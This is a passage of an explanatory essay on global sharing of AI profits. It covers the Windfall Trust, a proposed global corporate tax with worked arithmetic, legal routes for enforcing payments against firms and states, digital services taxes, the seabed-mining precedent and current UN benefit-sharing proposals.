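The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes research into a fund that would belong to all humanity and pay the most economically vulnerable first. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation. In a recorded talk, *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova listed legal forms that such a fund might take, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual trust of Islamic law.

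Windfall Trust now mostly helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. It calls itself a "policy accelerator", according to London Futurists' *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity*. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policy proposals and says the organisation wants to help countries write their own plans. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop the trust held in Washington in July 2026, where 46 people from AI laboratories, unions and other bodies worked through two possible futures.

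Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, still argues for a global dividend. In *The Missing Institution*, she says everyone has a claim because AI depends on public data and knowledge that people have built up together. If AI laboratories want broad exemptions from copyright, the public could ask for an income in return. But she thinks the original windfall clause is probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Her alternatives include public shareholdings in AI companies and taxes, part of which governments would pay into an international fund. She also suggests that AI developers could require large companies that automate many jobs to pay into the fund, but admits that this would last only while everyone found it convenient.

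Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* contains a more detailed proposal, which would change where the largest companies pay tax. It builds on Pillar One, a plan negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under Pillar One, the countries where a company makes its sales could tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of its revenue. The Windfall Trust proposal would gradually raise that share to as much as half.

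If the firm with $5 trillion in profits has revenue of $10 trillion, its profit above the 10% line is $4 trillion, and a quarter of that is $1 trillion. A country of 50 million people that buys 0.1% of the firm's products could tax $1 billion of this. At a rate of 25%, it would raise $250 million, or $5 per person. An equal worldwide split of the windfall payment would give its people $60 each. Even if countries could tax half of the profit above the line instead of a quarter, this country would raise only $10 per person, because the tax depends on spending and poor countries spend little. The tax has the advantage that a government would collect it by law. But Pillar One stalled, mainly over American objections, even though more than 140 countries had committed to the wider reform.

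The Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project also asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what a global AI fund should do. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 67% wanted the fund to pay cash directly to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. Yet 57% had said they would most want free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust their governments to provide them. Most respondents (64%) would start with the poorest regions, even where AI hadn't caused the poverty. The survey recruited people online and two-thirds were under 35, so its results don't represent world opinion. But its respondents clearly preferred something closer to the trust than to the other two sketches, with more for the poor.

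### Suing the company

If a firm stops paying a distributor that collects for the whole world, the distributor can sue in the firm's home country. Being foreign is no great handicap there, since American courts regularly hear contract claims by foreign organisations. The distributor would have difficulty if the home government sided with the firm, for example by passing a law that forbids the payments.

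The distributor then has to look for assets elsewhere. It would be best prepared if the agreement sent disputes to arbitration in a neutral country. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. A court in any of them could seize the firm's data centres or bank accounts there. It could often also order local customers to pay the distributor what they owed the firm, which could be a lot of money every month if the firm sells subscriptions around the world.

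A company's structure can defeat this approach, as claimants against Chevron discovered. A court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay for oil pollution, and the amount was $9.5 billion after appeals. Chevron had no significant assets left in Ecuador, so the claimants tried to collect from its Canadian subsidiary. An Ontario appeals court ruled in 2018 that the subsidiary's property didn't belong to the parent. An American judge had also found that the claimants' lawyer obtained the judgment by fraud, but the point about subsidiaries would apply to an honest claimant too. A windfall clause should therefore make the firm's main foreign subsidiaries guarantee the debt.

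The place of payment also matters. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), an English court refused to order a payment in Spain that Spanish law had made illegal. An American ban might therefore excuse the firm even in a London court if the clause required payment in California, but it would be a much weaker defence if the clause required payment in London.

### Suing the state

People abroad would find it harder to enforce a claim against a government, for instance if a state-owned AI fund stopped paying them a promised share. Under state immunity rules, one country's courts can usually hear claims about another state's commercial dealings, such as its bonds, but not about its acts of government, and deciding who receives a public dividend looks like an act of government. A state can waive its immunity in advance, as many do when they borrow, so a serious promise to foreigners would be a contract that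 includes a waiver.

A claimant who wins the case still has to collect the money, and a separate immunity protects most state property from seizure. In 2012 the hedge fund NML Capital, which held unpaid Argentine bonds, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release within weeks because warships are immune.

NML had more success by interfering with Argentina's other payments. A New York judge barred Argentina from paying the bondholders who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused. The banks that handled the payments obeyed, and Argentina defaulted on the reduced bonds in 2014. In 2016 it agreed to pay NML and three other large funds about $4.65 billion. This worked because Argentina needed American banks and wanted to borrow again. A foreign judge would have much less power over an American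 fund that paid Americans through American banks.

### Taxing sales and withholding supplies

A foreign government can tax what the company sells within its borders, even if no one promised it money. But thousands of old treaties between pairs of countries limit this, generally letting a government tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in its country. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there.

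Some countries tax revenue instead of profit. Kenya, which has no tax treaty with the United States, introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign digital companies' revenue in 2021 and later replaced it with a tax with an effective rate of 3%. Human Rights Watch reports that the two taxes raised $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June, or about 20 cents per Kenyan. They raised so little partly because a tax office in Nairobi can't easily check the accounts of a company in California.

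The United States has also threatened countries that try this. On 26 June 2026, Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The threat may be legally weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. The European Union didn't back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). Canada had given way a year earlier, dropping its tax the day before the first payments were due.

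A value-added tax is safer. About 170 countries already have one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and a government can extend it to AI subscriptions. Local sellers pay it too, so it is harder to call discriminatory. But companies usually pass it on to their customers, so Kenyans would pay most of it themselves.

A few countries could also withhold something the company needs. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and several Gulf states supply cheap energy for data centres. In October 2025, China showed that such pressure can influence the US government. It announced strict export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend some of their measures against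 each other for a year. But China was bargaining for itself, and an AI company could replace anything that most poor countries supply. Any country can block a company from its market, but the country's own businesses would then lose the service.

| Action | Does it need the home state's cooperation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suing in the home country | Yes | The home state can change the law |
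| Seizing the firm's assets abroad | No | Subsidiaries may own the assets |
| Seizing the home state's assets abroad | No | State immunity protects most of them |
| Taxing local sales | No, unless a tax treaty forbids it | Retaliation, and weak enforcement |
| Withholding chips, energy or market access | No | Few countries have enough leverage |

Only governments can use the last two. An individual Kenyan would depend on Kenya's government to act and then to share the proceeds.

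### The precedent of seabed mining

Governments have already tried to share the profits of an industry before it existed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared that the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, are "the common heritage of mankind". To mine them, companies would need a contract from a new body, the International Seabed Authority, which would share the proceeds with particular consideration for developing countries.

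The terms were demanding. A mining company would pay $1 million a year and then choose between two schedules. It could pay 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12%, or a smaller charge plus 35% to 70% of its net proceeds. It also had to offer its technology to the Authority's own mining company on commercial terms. President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial states stayed out too.

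To bring them in, negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994. The new agreement removed the limits on production and the compulsory sale of technology. It replaced the fixed payment schedule with a general requirement that payments be fair and similar to those for mining on land. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if the country joined. Germany, Japan, Britain and France then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

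More than forty years after the convention, the world has received no share of seabed mining profits, because nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, whose holders pay fees and train some scientists from developing countries. Its members ended their July 2025 meetings without agreeing on rules for mining, including the royalty. Even a successful mine might not pay out much. If it sold $2 billion of metals a year and paid a 5% royalty, the royalty would come to just over one cent a year for each person in the world.

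The United States has begun to bypass the Authority. A 1980 law lets it license American companies to mine the international seabed. The law originally imposed a tax of 0.75% of the minerals' value, meant to be shared under a future treaty, but the tax expired in 1990. On 24 April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the law and to study whether international benefit-sharing was feasible. Five days later, the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied to mine an area of the Pacific. The parent had previously worked through the Authority, with Nauru as one of its sponsors. In January 2026 the American licensing agency combined the exploration and mining applications into one faster procedure, and the company filed for a larger area.

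The Authority's secretary-general objected that mining without its approval would break international law, but the Authority can't fine an American company or stop its ships. Other countries could refuse to handle the metals. The company plans to use a smelter in Japan, which has joined the convention and so has arguably agreed not to recognise an American permit.

This precedent suggests that signing early doesn't guarantee keeping good terms. Poor countries won a detailed claim in 1982, when seabed mining was still hypothetical, and gave up much of it to attract states whose companies could do the mining. The largest of those states stayed out anyway. The profits never came, so we can't tell from this case whether a profitable industry would have paid. Supporters of sharing AI profits start from a weaker legal position, because no treaty has declared AI a common heritage and private companies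 already own it.

### Who is asking for a share now?

Most current international proposals emphasize sharing the means to use and build AI more than sharing cash. Dennis and Manning's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing to include both. They find that supporters of benefit sharing usually want to promote development, help poorer countries make their own technological choices, or strengthen alliances. These aims can conflict, since a government that shares AI to win allies will choose recipients by loyalty.

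In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries. Countries or companies would contribute voluntarily. The fund's target is $3 billion, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). That is under 1% of one year's payment in the windfall example. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for rules that make benefit-sharing easier. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries risk depending on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on those countries' national data.

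Researchers have similar priorities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Those limits could give the countries that hold the technology a reason to refuse to share it. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development purposes at the UN's Global Pulse, wants a large effort to build AI for the needs of poorer countries, as a complement to sharing the money. A country that can run its own useful systems keeps that benefit even if a foreign company stops paying, though it still has to find the computing power.

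The proposal with the most legal force is a UN tax treaty that dozens of governments are negotiating and could adopt in 2027. African countries want it to let governments tax companies that have paying customers in their country or otherwise deal with its market, even without an office there. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has walked out of the talks. The treaty wouldn't bind the United States unless it joined, and wouldn't by itself change the tax treaties that many governments already have with it. Those governments would have to renegotiate or cancel their existing treaties before they could tax American AI profits in the new way. But they would be acting together, which would make it more expensive for the United States to punish them all.
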